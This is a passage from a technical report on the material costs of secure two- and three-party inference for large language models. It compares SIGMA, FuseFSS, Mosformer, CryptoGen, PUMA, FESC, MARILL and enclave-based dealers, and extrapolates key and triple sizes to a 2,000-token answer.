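Gupta and colleagues shrink the tables by using properties of each function. SiLU, the activation function in Llama models, differs from ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, only between −16 and 16, and the difference is symmetric around zero. A 1,024-entry table of this difference is accurate enough. For the exponential, they split a 16-bit input into two 8-bit halves, look up each half in a 256-entry table, and multiply the results. This takes about a hundredth of the computation of a single 16-bit table.

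### Why wider numbers need larger keys

Each level of the tree adds a correction of 129 bits to the key, made up of a 127-bit value and two control bits. The walk can stop seven levels early, because one 128-bit value supplies the answers for the last 128 leaves. For a d-bit input with d above 7, Gupta and colleagues give the key size as

129 × (d − 7) + 254 bits.

The following sizes, in bytes per party, come from this formula and the ones they give for other operations.

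| Operation | 32-bit numbers | 48-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Test whether a number is negative | 419 | 677 | 935 |
| Truncation by 12 bits, any number | 367 | 633 | 899 |
| Truncation by 12 bits, small numbers only | 124 | 130 | 136 |
| Lookup in a table of 256 entries | 57 | 61 | 65 |

Each extra bit in a number adds about 16 bytes to a comparison key, so SIGMA uses the fewest bits that preserve the model's accuracy. With 48-bit numbers, Llama 2 7B correctly predicted the last word of a passage 69.92 percent of the time, compared with 70.17 percent for the unprotected model.

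The truncation rows matter because SIGMA does not have each party truncate its own share. That shortcut occasionally produces a large error, and Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 result that it does not meet the standard definition of security. SIGMA uses keys instead, including smaller ones for numbers known to be well below the limit.

Every secret value needs its own mask and therefore its own key, but several tests of the same value can share a key. To compute the activation function GeLU on a GPU, SIGMA compares the same masked value with three different constants. For each comparison, each party shifts the public masked value by the constant and walks the same tree again. This makes the key material for a GeLU 1.8 times smaller than in the CPU version but requires 50% more computation. The extra computation is worthwhile on a GPU because moving keys from main memory takes longer than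 evaluating them. For BERT-large, a text-reading model with 330 million weights, moving keys took half of the online time.

### What the dealer buys

With its keys in place, SIGMA ran Llama 2 7B on a 128-token prompt in 23 seconds and Llama 2 13B in 38 seconds. Each party had one GPU, and a 9.4-gigabit link connected them. The 7B model needed 12 gigabytes of online traffic.

On models small enough for both systems, SIGMA was 12 to 19 times as fast as CrypTen. CrypTen also gets its material from a dealer, so the speedup shows the benefit of the keys more than of the dealer. *FuseFSS* offers a rough comparison with BumbleBee, which two parties can run without a dealer. BumbleBee took 287 seconds for GPT-2 on a 128-token input, while SIGMA took 1.4 seconds. Part of the gap arises because BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors and SIGMA on GPUs. But SIGMA would probably still have a large advantage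 on the same hardware, because Gupta and colleagues report that SIGMA on ordinary processors was faster than CrypTen on GPUs, which took 20 seconds for GPT-2.

The online times leave out the keys themselves:

| Model, 128 tokens | Keys per party (GiB) | Making the keys | Sending the keys | Online phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.3 | 1.3 s | 12 s | 1.5 s |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | 76.2 | 6.2 s | 65 s | 7.2 s |
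| Llama 2 7B | 255.4 | 20 s | 217 s | 23 s |
| Llama 2 13B | 419.0 | 41 s | 357 s | 38 s |

The sizes that Gupta and colleagues label as gigabytes are evidently in gibibytes (GiB), units of 2³⁰ bytes that are about 7 percent larger. *FuseFSS* lists 18.08 gigabytes for the SIGMA keys of BERT-base, where Gupta and colleagues list 16.84, and the other models that both papers tested show the same ratio. The keys for Llama 2 7B are therefore 274 ordinary gigabytes.

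Sending the keys accounts for 83 percent of the total time for Llama 2 7B. The times in the table exactly match how long a 9.4-gigabit link would take to send one party's keys if the sizes were in ordinary gigabytes. The correct time for Llama 2 7B is 233 seconds, and a dealer that serves both parties over a single link needs twice as long.

Parties in different cities would wait much longer. Gupta and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B over a 305-megabit-per-second link with a 60-millisecond round trip, and the online phase took 5.7 minutes. Sending one party's keys over the same link would take two hours.

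### The fixed part of the keys

*FuseFSS* also measured SIGMA's keys for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on shorter prompts. They took up 71.6 GiB at 16 tokens, 95.7 GiB at 32 and 146.1 GiB at 64. A straight line fitted to these sizes gives about 46 GiB plus 1.55 GiB per token. At 128 tokens that comes to 245 GiB, 10 GiB less than the size in the SIGMA paper.

Attention explains the shortfall, because the number of scores grows with the square of the prompt length. For a prompt of n tokens, the curve

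48.2 + 1.44n + 0.00139n² GiB

passes through all three points and predicts 255.4 GiB at 128 tokens, which matches the published figure.

The fixed part is almost certainly the mask on the weights. The 32 layers of the model contain 6,476,005,376 weights, and at 8 bytes each, one party's shares of their masks take up 48.25 GiB, or 52 ordinary gigabytes. The match also confirms that the sizes are for one party. (The output matrix, which would add another gigabyte, seems to be missing from the keys.)

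A fit to the key sizes in *FuseFSS* gives the same fixed part, 48.3 GiB, so its Llama runs evidently kept the model's weights masked, as SIGMA does. However, *FuseFSS* describes the weights as public by default, in which case they would need no mask.

Truncation seems to account for much of the growth in key size with each token. The weight matrices in the layers produce 1.36 million results per token. If each result takes the 633-byte key for general truncation, these keys total 0.86 gigabytes per token, more than half of the 1.55 gigabytes (1.44 GiB) in the curve. The 352,256 activation values account for much less.

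The attention term is about 3 kilobytes per score. The earlier estimate of 2.75 terabytes for activations and exponentials allowed only one kilobyte per exponential. In SIGMA, each score also goes through truncation and a comparison to find the maximum, and the exponential needs a comparison, two table lookups and further truncations.

### How FuseFSS makes the keys smaller

SIGMA has a separately designed protocol for each function. *FuseFSS* replaces these with a compiler, a program that turns a description of a function into a protocol. The description divides the possible inputs into intervals and gives a simple polynomial for each one. For any function, the parties evaluate at most two sets of keys on the masked input. One set gives the results of all the comparisons the function needs, and the other gives shares of the coefficients for the interval containing the input, without revealing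 which interval that is. The parties finish with a few ordinary multiplications.

The compiler pads all keys to the same length because differences in length would reveal something about the mask. Adding a mask shifts all the intervals, and one of them may wrap around the end of the number range and split in two, which would make the key longer without padding. For one GeLU, padding raised the key size from 2,464 to 2,848 bytes and the evaluation time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

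The material for activation functions alone became five to six times smaller than in SIGMA. Across whole BERT and GPT-type models, the keys shrank by 20 to 24 percent and the online phase ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast. The saving on the Llama model was smaller:

| Llama 7B | SIGMA keys | FuseFSS keys | Saving | SIGMA online | FuseFSS online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 71.6 GiB | 69.0 GiB | 4% | 6.1 s | 5.6 s |
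| 32 tokens | 95.7 GiB | 90.2 GiB | 6% | 7.7 s | 6.5 s |
| 64 tokens | 146.1 GiB | 134.2 GiB | 8% | 10.9 s | 8.9 s |

On short prompts, the weight masks make up most of the key size, and a better protocol for activation functions cannot shrink them. The saving from such a protocol grows with the length of the text.

### From a short prompt to a 2,000-token answer

No published run comes close to 2,000 tokens, so any figure for that length is an extrapolation. Continuing the straight line gives 3.4 terabytes of SIGMA keys per party, which would take 48 minutes to send at 9.4 gigabits per second. The curve that includes attention gives a much higher and more plausible estimate:

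| Estimate for 2,000 tokens, per party | SIGMA | FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|
| Weight masks, once | 0.05 TB | 0.05 TB |
| Keys in proportion to length | 3.1 TB | 2.7 TB |
| Keys for attention scores | 6.0 TB | 4.4 TB |
| Total | 9.1 TB | 7.2 TB |
| Transfer at 9.4 gigabits per second | 2.2 hours | 1.7 hours |

At the speed in SIGMA's test, the dealer would need about 11 minutes to make the 9.1 terabytes. The estimate above for two rivals who make authenticated matrix triples themselves was 20 days of computing, but those triples also protect against cheating, which SIGMA's keys do not.

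This is a long extrapolation, from 128 tokens to 2,000, and not all the data fit it. *FuseFSS* also lists key sizes for Llama 3.1 8B at 16, 32 and 64 tokens, and these lie on an exact straight line with no visible attention term, which is hard to explain for a model whose attention covers the whole prompt. SIGMA's other measurements do support faster-than-linear growth. When GPT-2's prompt grew eightfold, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, the online traffic grew 19-fold and the time 14-fold.

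The published runs also processed a whole prompt in a single pass instead of writing an answer token by token. With a key-value cache, the 2,000 small passes needed for an answer compute about as many attention scores as one large pass, so the estimate should still roughly hold. The estimate assumes that the parties reuse the same weight masks in every pass, which is safe because the weights do not change. *FuseFSS*, however, uses all new material for each run. Fresh weight masks for every token would add 104 terabytes and another day of transfer.

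Without a cache, the same curve gives about 7,200 terabytes of keys per party, or ten weeks of transfer.

Even with a cache, the keys are too large to fit in memory. Each machine in the SIGMA test had a terabyte of main memory and a GPU with 46 gigabytes, so the 9.1 terabytes of keys would have to come from disk or directly from the dealer. The first token needs about 1.5 gigabytes of keys, which take 1.3 seconds to send, and the last needs about 7.5 gigabytes, which take 6.4 seconds.

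The dealer could send these keys while the model is running, because the online phase is also slow. SIGMA's times for 16, 32 and 64 tokens suggest that a pass takes about 4.5 seconds however few tokens it processes. Part of this is presumably spent moving the weight masks to the GPU. At that rate, 2,000 passes would take about two and a half hours, slightly longer than sending the keys. The parties would have to wait for the dealer only in the last third of the answer, and they could avoid this wait if the dealer started sending keys early.

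### Keys that expose cheating

SIGMA's keys have the same weakness as Beaver's triples. By altering its share of an opened value, a party can change the underlying secret without being detected.

*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for two parties with authenticated comparison keys, which use the same principle as the tags in SPDZ.

The protection makes the keys larger. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that SHARK builds on the classic comparison key, which is twice as long as a newer compact type. At the time of SHARK, nobody knew how to make the compact type secure against malicious parties. SIGMA's one-walk comparison uses the compact idea, so SHARK's comparison keys should be at least twice as long as SIGMA's at the same bit width. Tags also double the size of ordinary shares, including the weight masks. If all of SIGMA's material doubled,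 a 2,000-token answer would need about 18 terabytes per party. *LightShark* presents the first authenticated version of the compact key, which should remove some of the extra size.

SHARK still relies on a separate dealer to make the keys. In the test that Gupta, Chandran and colleagues publish with their code, the user runs the dealer on both machines before the two parties start. This is enough to measure speed, but a machine that makes both parties' keys can learn every mask, so parties who don't trust each other would have to give the role to someone else. The tags would not protect them from this dealer, who could issue a wrong key with a matching tag.

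### Three servers that check one another's keys

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate dealer by using three servers, at most one of which may be malicious. Each server makes keys for the other two, and those two check the keys before using them.

Suppose a server makes a key with the hidden point 5 among the positions 0 to 7, and also gives the recipients shares of the number 5. The recipients evaluate the key at all eight positions, which gives them shares of eight entries. A verification protocol confirms that at most one entry is non-zero. The recipients add up their shares of all the entries and open the total, which must be 1. They also multiply each entry by its position, add up the results and subtract the sum from the shared number, which must give zero. If the server shared a 6 instead of a 5, the result is 1 and the protocol stops. The recipients never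 learn the hidden point.

This check requires the recipients to evaluate every position, which would be impossible for a 32-bit comparison with 4 billion inputs. *Mosformer* therefore splits the comparison of x and y into many small tests. The servers compute a count for each bit position and use one small key per bit to test whether the count is zero. A count is zero only at the highest position where the bits differ, and only if x has a 0 there and y has a 1. For x = 3 (0011) and y = 5 (0101), the counts are 1, 0, 3, 3, so x is smaller. For x = 7 (0111) and y = 5, they are 1, 1, 2, 2, so x is not smaller.

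Many small keys take up more space than one large key. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, the keys for one 32-bit comparison take up 5.3 kilobytes, compared with 419 bytes in SIGMA. Each server must also hold keys from both of the others, because every comparison runs once with each server making the keys. Each server therefore stores about 25 times as much key data per comparison as in SIGMA.

To reduce the total key size, *Mosformer* uses 16-bit numbers for activation functions and 32-bit numbers for softmax. The narrower numbers reduced BERT-base's accuracy by up to 1.7 percent on the tested tasks and raised GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 2.4 percent. Rivals who want an exact test score might prefer wider numbers, which require larger keys.

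| Mosformer, 1-gigabit network | Offline data, semi-honest | Offline data, malicious | Offline time, malicious | Online time, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | 20.2 GB | 33.7 GB | 274 s | 39 s |
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | 40.4 GB | 67.4 GB | 548 s | 59 s |

Protection against cheating increases the offline data by two thirds, and sending that data takes nearly all of the offline time. For BERT-base, the 67 gigabytes are 3.7 times the size of SIGMA's keys for one party. At the same ratio, a 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 7B would need about 34 terabytes. This estimate is rough because the largest models tested in *Mosformer* have little more than 100 million weights.

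Two rivals would need to find a third server to take part in the whole computation, whereas a dealer can leave once it has delivered the keys. The third server could not supply a wrong key unnoticed, but it could still collude with either rival to reconstruct all the weights and prompts, because each server holds two of the three shares of every secret.

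## CryptoGen, PUMA and FESC: computations that need less material

Competing systems can also change the computation so that it needs less random material. They can multiply under encryption, add a third computing party, or run a model that needs fewer operations on secret data.

### CryptoGen: matrix products under encryption

CryptoGen, by Zhang and colleagues, uses homomorphic encryption to avoid triples for matrix products. The prompt owner encrypts its values under its own key, and the model owner multiplies the ciphertexts by the weights. The model owner knows the weights, so nobody has to share or mask them. In attention, both factors depend on the prompt, so the model owner multiplies one ciphertext by another. For Llama 2 7B, a 2,000-token answer needs 128 GB of matrix triples even with kept masks, and this approach would remove all of them.

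Homomorphic encryption is poorly suited to activation functions and softmax, so the parties switch to secret shares for these steps. The model owner subtracts a random number r from an encrypted value v, and the prompt owner decrypts v − r, which leaves them with r and v − r as their shares of v. Since the model owner picks r alone, the switch itself needs no correlated randomness.

The steps on shares do need precomputed material. CryptoGen takes its protocols for these steps from BOLT, an earlier two-party system, and they run on oblivious transfers. For softmax, the parties subtract the largest score from every score and write each result as p − z·ln 2, where z is a whole number and p lies between −ln 2 and 0. They approximate the exponential of p with a short polynomial, then halve the result z times, using the secret bits of z to select the right shift. The comparisons, products and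 selections in these steps all use up material.

The activations and exponentials in a 2,000-token answer would therefore still take the roughly 340 billion transfers estimated earlier, a number that grows faster than the length of the text.

The encrypted cache saves some of this material. Without it, generating 448 tokens after a 64-token prompt would take about 250 times as many activations.

### How the encrypted cache grows

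Zhang and colleagues describe CryptoGen's memory use as near-linear in the length of the text, but elsewhere they call the memory for attention and feed-forward layers flat. The size of the ciphertexts helps to reconcile these descriptions. Each ciphertext has 8,192 slots and takes up about 450 KB. In GPT-2 base, the model they tested, each token adds 768 key entries and 768 value entries in each of 12 layers. If the model owner fills every slot, the cache of these entries grows from about 65 MB at 64 tokens to 520 MB at 512. This growth is linear but would hardly show on a test machine with 125 GB of memory.

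CryptoGen shifts each new key or value to the next free slot and adds it to an existing ciphertext. With a separate ciphertext for each new vector, the cache would take up 5.5 GB at 512 tokens.

With the same ciphertext size, Llama 2 7B would need 29 GB for the cache of a 2,000-token answer. Ordinary 64-bit shares of that cache take 4.2 GB per party. Computation time also grows with length. In one layer of GPT-2, the attention products took 0.6 seconds at 64 tokens and 57 seconds at 512, about 95 times as long for 8 times as many tokens.

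### What the semi-honest setting leaves out

Each operation on a ciphertext adds noise, so the parties occasionally have to refresh the cache. The model owner masks a noisy ciphertext, the prompt owner decrypts it and encrypts the result again, and the model owner removes the mask. The model owner can also draw this mask alone. In runs of up to 512 tokens, refreshing took less than 1 percent of the total time.

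The refresh also lets a dishonest prompt owner alter the cached key. If the owner adds 1 to the masked number before encrypting it again, the key changes by 1 for the rest of the answer, and the model owner cannot detect the change. Zhang and colleagues assume semi-honest parties and leave out malicious behaviour, checks on the correctness of the result, and side channels such as timing. Rivals would have to address all three, and authentication tags or proofs would bring back some of the material and computation that the design saves.

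### PUMA: a third party instead of triples

With three computing parties, a multiplication needs no triple. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) runs language models this way using replicated secret sharing, in which each party holds two of the three shares of every secret. The secrets x and y are split as x = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ and y = y₀ + y₁ + y₂. The model owner holds shares 0 and 1 of each, the prompt owner holds shares 1 and 2, and a third party holds shares 2 and 0.

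The product xy has nine terms, and at least one party can compute each term alone:

z₀ = x₀y₀ + x₁y₀ + x₀y₁ (model owner)

z₁ = x₁y₁ + x₂y₁ + x₁y₂ (prompt owner)

z₂ = x₂y₂ + x₀y₂ + x₂y₀ (third party)

The sum z₀ + z₁ + z₂ equals xy. Each party now has one share of the product but needs two for the next multiplication, so it has to receive one from a neighbour. Before sending its share, each party adds a random number αᵢ to it, where α₀ + α₁ + α₂ = 0.

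The example multiplies the weight 12 by the input 7 again, modulo 256:

| | Model owner | Prompt owner | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of x = 12 | 200, 100 | 100, 224 | 224, 200 |
| Shares of y = 7 | 90, 30 | 30, 143 | 143, 90 |
| Own part of the product, zᵢ | 232 | 212 | 152 |
| Random number αᵢ | 40 | 25 | 191 |
| Sends zᵢ + αᵢ | 16, to the third party | 237, to the model owner | 87, to the prompt owner |
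| Shares of xy | 16, 237 | 237, 87 | 87, 16 |

The three different shares, 16, 237 and 87, add up to 340, which wraps to 84.

Without the random numbers, the model owner would receive 212. It knows the weight and therefore all three shares of x, so it could narrow the prompt owner's input from 256 possibilities to four.

The random numbers take almost no storage because each pair of parties only has to agree on a short seed once. For each multiplication, every party expands its two seeds and subtracts one result from the other. Across all parties, each expansion is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero.

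For a matrix product, each party adds up its terms locally and sends only one number per entry of the result. When a matrix of width 4,096 is multiplied by a vector, each party sends 4,096 numbers, regardless of the number of weights. Over the 2,000-token answer, the matrix products have 5.1 billion results, so each party sends about 41 GB while the model runs and stores no triples for them. Each party does store two shares of every weight, which take up about 106 GB for Llama 2 7B.

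Comparisons work the same way with bits, and each AND gate adds one bit of traffic per party. The 170 billion gates in the earlier estimate would add up to 21 GB of traffic per party. PUMA's approximations use more comparisons than that estimate assumes, for example three for each GeLU. The *Mosformer* protocol also uses three servers, but its comparisons use up stored keys.

PUMA is slow even though it needs no triples. It took about five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-weight Llama model, and at that rate 2,000 tokens would take about a week.

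Ditto, a later system, also uses three-party sharing but represents some values with fewer bits. A 32-bit share needs half the storage and communication of a 64-bit one. Ditto fine-tunes the model, changing its weights, to keep it accurate at the lower precision.

### Any two of the three parties can recover everything

In the table, the third party holds 224 and 200, and the prompt owner holds 100 and 224. Together they have 200, 100 and 224, which add up to 524 and wrap to 12, the secret weight. The third party and the model owner can recover the prompts in the same way, since any two parties hold all three shares.

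The third party could leak all of Llama 2 7B to the prompt owner by sending a 53 GB file with the one share of each weight that the prompt owner lacks. The protocol would run as usual, and the model owner would see no sign of the leak. PUMA therefore guarantees privacy only if at most one party is corrupt and that party still follows the protocol.

The model owner and the client can be two of the computing parties, with an outsider as the third. As with the third server in *Mosformer*, each has to trust the outsider not to collude with the other. The outsider also has to take part until the last token, because the run stops if it drops out.

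### FESC: a model whose demand grows linearly

*FESC* replaces the transformer with a state-space model called Mamba-2. Such a model has no key-value cache. It summarises the text so far in a state of fixed size and updates that state with each token. In simplified form, an update is

new state = a × old state + u,

where a and u depend on the current token. The parties carry out the updates and the other large linear steps under encryption, and use triples only for the functions in between.

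The researchers count these triples for a model with 12 layers. Let E be the number of channels (1,536), s the state size per channel (128) and H the number of heads (24). Each token then needs

11E + 8s + 10H + 2 = 18,162

triples per layer, or 217,944 in all 12 layers. Nearly three quarters go to the activation function SiLU, at four triples per value. The token's position does not appear in the formula, so a text twice as long needs exactly twice as many triples:

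| Tokens | Triples | Sent by a dealer, both parties together | Traffic with oblivious transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 27.9 million | 0.92 GB | 8.4 GB |
| 512 | 111.6 million | 3.68 GB | 33.5 GB |
| 1,024 | 223.2 million | 7.37 GB | 67.0 GB |
| 2,048 | 446.3 million | 14.73 GB | 133.9 GB |

The dealer's figures come to 33 bytes per triple, exactly enough for six 44-bit shares. *FESC* assumes about 300 bytes per triple for oblivious transfer. The total is small enough that the rivals could make the triples themselves. The two Amazon servers in the LowGear test would make 446 million triples in about 33 minutes.

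CryptoGen shows that encryption alone would not make the demand for material grow linearly with text length. For each token, a transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads computes 144 exponentials per token of context, or about 300 million over 2,048 tokens. The state-space model computes 288 per token regardless of position, or about 590,000 in total.

### What the triple budget leaves out

The table excludes the material for comparisons. Generating 2,048 tokens takes about 166 million comparisons, based on the counts *FESC* lists for each function. If each comparison used a SIGMA-type key of about 600 bytes, the keys would add 100 GB per party, far more than the triples.

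The model is also much smaller than Llama 2 7B. A state-space model of the same design with 64 layers, 8,192 channels and 128 heads would have about 6.5 billion weights. For 2,000 tokens, the formula gives 11.8 billion triples, or 390 GB from a dealer at 33 bytes each, and the function counts give 4.3 billion comparisons. Llama 2 7B would need 5.5 billion comparisons, assuming two per activation and two per attention score. At 8,000 tokens, the state-space model would need 17 billion and Llama 71 billion. Linear growth therefore saves relatively few comparisons at 2,000 tokens but far more on longer texts.

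There is a further difficulty for generated answers. *FESC* processes a complete document and returns a prediction, so all the tokens are available at the start. This matters because 2,048 encrypted updates in a row would add too much noise. The system avoids such a long chain by combining updates in pairs. Applying a₁ and u₁, then a₂ and u₂, gives

a₂(a₁ × state + u₁) + u₂ = a₂a₁ × state + (a₂u₁ + u₂).

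The result has the same form as a single update, so the parties can combine the pairs again. The number of multiplications in a row therefore grows only with the logarithm of the length. During generation, the next update does not exist until the model has produced the next token, so the parties would probably have to refresh the encrypted state regularly, as CryptoGen does with its cache. This would add messages and computation but no triples.

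### Thinner matrices

Designers who want to keep a transformer can shrink its secret parts. Tang and colleagues, for example, replace weight matrices with pairs of thinner ones. This reduced the number of triples for linear layers by 55 percent in BERT-large and by 17 to 56 percent in the other models tested. They also truncate only after the second of the two multiplications, removing twice as many bits, so the extra multiplication needs no extra truncation material.

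In BERT-large, the first layer was left intact, and the other matrices were each factored into two, with an inner dimension equal to a quarter of the original matrix's smaller side. The same settings would reduce the weights used per token in Llama 2 7B from 6.6 to 2.8 billion and save 57 percent of the ordinary triples.

With kept masks, the benefit is smaller and eventually disappears. The one-time masks shrink by 30 GB, but the extra vectors between the thin matrices add about 3.6 MB per token. After about 8,500 tokens across all answers, the thinner model has used more material than the original, though making the products still takes less computing.

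The parties can also see the inner dimensions, since a protocol cannot hide the size of the matrices it multiplies.

### Public layers and small private updates

Many companies build their models by fine-tuning an open one on private data. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents MARILL, a framework that keeps as much of the open model as possible out of the secure computation by fine-tuning only the top layers. The prompt owner runs the unchanged lower layers on its own machine and enters the result into the secure computation. If half the layers are private, the secure part needs about half the material.

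The public layers must all come first, because a public layer after a private one would receive secret inputs. Multiplying shares by its public weights would use no material, but computing its activations and softmax would.

MARILL's second technique uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B. Developers normally merge the three into one matrix, W + AB, which makes all the weights private. MARILL keeps them separate, so only A and B are secret. For an input x, the parties multiply x by the public W without any triples, then multiply x by A and the result by B. For a square matrix of width 3,200 and an inner dimension of 64, this takes 25 times fewer secret multiplications. If every matrix in the layers of Llama 2 7B had such an update and the output matrix stayed public, the one-time masks would shrink from 53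 GB to about 1.3 GB.

LoRA does not reduce the number of comparisons. At 2,048 tokens, Rathee and colleagues found that comparisons, truncation and similar steps took more than 88 percent of the time and traffic in the fastest settings, which use a dealer or a third computing party. They therefore also merge attention heads. Merging four heads into one keeps all the weights but produces a quarter as many attention scores, so Llama 2 7B would need about 0.5 billion exponentials instead of 2.05 billion for the 2,000-token answer.

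With public layers, the prompt owner enters a long vector of numbers instead of tokens. A malicious owner could choose a vector that no text produces, perhaps to learn about the weights. Rathee and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs that the vector comes from real tokens and that each new token matches the one the model just generated.

### Whether the test still measures the rival's model

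A tester wants to know how the rival's existing model behaves. Running a Mamba model in place of the rival's transformer would save material but wouldn't show this, because the Mamba model has different weights and has learned different things. Using thinner matrices stays closer to the original model, but the approximation can still be poor. BERT-large's score fell from 96 percent by more than 10 percentage points after this change. Retraining can recover much of such a loss, but the tester would then be examining a newly trained model.

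MARILL's changes have similar effects. On a programming test, a fully fine-tuned model solved 61.0 percent of the problems, compared with 56.7 percent with half the layers public, 57.9 percent with merged heads, and 55.5 percent with both changes. Rathee and colleagues consider this loss reasonable for a cheaper service. In a contest, a few points could decide the result, and the model owner could also train the substitute to do well on the expected test.

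Similar average scores would not show that the two models produce the same long answers, because small differences add up. If the substitute picks a different token only once in 1,000 steps, about 86 percent of 2,000-token answers will contain at least one change, and everything after that token may differ. The rivals could estimate how often the models disagree by running both on a random sample of short prompts. If the next token matches on all 300 prompts, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate of disagreement is below 1 percent, but that limit is still far too high to ensure that long answers match.

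CryptoGen and PUMA keep the original weights, but they round numbers and approximate some functions. CryptoGen raised GPT-2's perplexity by about 0.1 percent on two of three text collections and by 1.8 percent on the third. PUMA's approximation of GeLU is off by at most about 0.014. These errors are much smaller than the effects of changing the model, but they too could occasionally change a token.

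Some of the savings do not change the model. If the rival built its model by adding LoRA updates to an open one, keeping the updates separate gives the same answers apart from rounding. The same holds for lower layers that the rival never changed. The rival would have to reveal which open model it started from and which parts are still public. Rathee and colleagues note that neither method helps with a model that its owner trained privately from the start, which is the likely case when two leading developers test each other's models.

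## SilentFlow and enclave pairs: trusted hardware makes the material

Developers who trained their models privately from the start can't make most of the weights public, so they need nearly the full amount of material. A dealer is the fastest source, and the dealer can be a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. An enclave is a part of a processor that is meant to hide its code and data from everyone, including the machine's owner. Through remote attestation, the chip signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, so each rival can check that the other's enclave runs the dealer program they both inspected.

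In most of these systems, each rival has one enclave. The two enclaves set up a shared secret seed and expand it into the same random numbers. For the triple in the first section, both compute a = 50, b = 31, c = 14 and the shares of each. One enclave gives the model owner the shares 180, 5 and 99, and the other gives the prompt owner 126, 26 and 171. The rivals then multiply 12 by 7 outside the enclaves, as before. No triples cross the network, and neither enclave receives the weight or the input.

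### A dealer program or the whole model

The rivals could also run the whole model inside one enclave, which would be much faster. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues put the overhead of one such system, PRIVADO, at less than 20 percent. By comparison, the secure computation that Rajore and colleagues tested was about 250 times slower than an unprotected run.

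A dealer program has the advantage of being short. Otak, which Nawaz and colleagues built in 2020, runs fewer than 1,300 lines of code in its enclaves. PRIVADO and a similar system run 14.6 to 29.2 times as much, or roughly 19,000 to 38,000 lines. Any of those lines could contain a bug that leaks secrets, so both rivals would have to inspect them all.

The two approaches also differ in what a breach exposes. An attacker who reads an enclave running the whole model gets the weights and prompts directly, while one who reads a dealer's enclave gets only random numbers, which are useless without the values the parties opened during the run.

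The rivals, however, have those values, so a prompt owner who manages to read its own enclave can remove the masks from them, just as it could by colluding with the dealer. If the rivals keep one mask on the weights, the short seed behind that mask is enough to recover the whole model. A dealer's enclave therefore protects well against outsiders but poorly against the machine's owner. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teedao* that researchers have broken several types of trusted hardware.

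### Recorded runs and later breaches

A breach can expose a run that ended years earlier. Suppose the receiver in an oblivious transfer has a real choice bit of 1 and a prepared random bit of 1. It sends their XOR, 0, which reveals nothing by itself. But if the sender records the 0 and later obtains the seed, it can recompute the prepared bit and recover the real one. Doing this for every recorded message gives the sender the other party's shares, which it can add to its own to recover the secrets.

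Deleting used masks doesn't prevent this while the seed still exists. The enclaves could instead replace the seed with a hash of itself after each token and erase the old one. A thief who stole the current seed could then compute later masks but not earlier ones. The enclaves must also erase the keys they used to agree on the first seed, or a thief with a recording of that exchange could use the keys to recover it.

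The weights are harder to protect this way. The enclaves need the weight mask A for every token, so they can erase it only at the end of an answer. For the next answer, they would draw a new A and the model owner would send a new D = W − A. For Llama 2 7B, D is 53 GB and takes 18 seconds to send on a 24-gigabit link. The weights stay the same, so a breach during any answer still reveals them, but between answers the enclaves hold nothing that would unmask the recordings.

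### Otak: enclaves from three makers

In Otak, two cloud providers hold shares of both the weights and the inputs. In its simplest version, one enclave at each provider makes function secret sharing keys for comparisons and matrix triples with a kept weight mask.

Nawaz and colleagues then move the matrix triples out of the enclaves to reduce the trusted code. Ordinary machines at the two providers make the triples with homomorphic secret sharing. The machines exchange encryptions of their shares of the input mask, and each then multiplies the combined ciphertext by its share of the weight mask, without further messages. One multiplication of this kind handles up to 8,192 pairs of numbers and took 3.6 milliseconds. At that rate, the 6.6 billion multiplications for one token of Llama 2 7B would take 48 minutes on one core, or about 45 seconds on 64 cores. The whole answer would take about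 25 hours, compared with an estimated 20 days for SPDZ-style authenticated matrix triples.

Otak still uses enclaves to generate the comparison keys, but it divides trust among three manufacturers. Each provider uses one enclave from each manufacturer, and the two enclaves from the same manufacturer share a seed. Each pair contributes one random number to every mask, so the mask is r₀ + r₁ + r₂ and no single enclave holds the whole mask.

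Making a key is more complicated because the dealer has to follow a hidden path down a tree and expand a random value at every node. The three enclaves hold each value as XOR shares and exchange parts of these shares so that each enclave gets a different third of the value. Each enclave then expands its third locally and uses the result as its share in the next step. In one example, this reduced traffic between the enclaves from 1.6 megabytes with a general three-party protocol to 60 kilobytes.

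The masks stay secret even if an attacker reads all the enclaves of one make and one provider's ordinary machines. The security proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol and that the two providers do not collude. Cloud providers offered only Intel's SGX enclaves at the time, so the prototype used two SGX machines and an ordinary AMD machine at each provider. It measured the overhead of using three makers but did not provide the protection.

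| Otak, one ReLU activation | One enclave per provider | Three per provider |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 1.3 ms | 5.8 ms |
| Local traffic | 13.9 KB | 336.8 KB |
| Traffic between providers | 18 bytes | 18 bytes |

The largest model tested was ResNet-32, an image classifier. If each of the 2.75 billion activations and exponentials in a 2,000-token answer used the same resources as one ReLU, three enclaves per provider would need about half a year of processor time and 930 terabytes of local traffic. One enclave per provider would need 41 days and 38 terabytes.

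### SilentFlow: oblivious transfers without messages

Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues (2025), in *Silentflow*, use one enclave per party and make only oblivious transfers. They designed the system for sensors and wearable devices, which have so little memory that they must make material in many small batches. It follows Ferret's method of expanding short seeds but replaces the messages with a seed that the two enclaves share:

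1. Each enclave contributes a random number, and the sum becomes the seed.
2. Both enclaves compute the first small stock of correlated transfers, and each releases only its own party's half.
3. For each tree, the sender's enclave releases the root, from which the sender computes all the leaves. The receiver's enclave chooses a secret leaf. It releases the nodes that branch off the path to that leaf, and the leaf itself masked with Δ.
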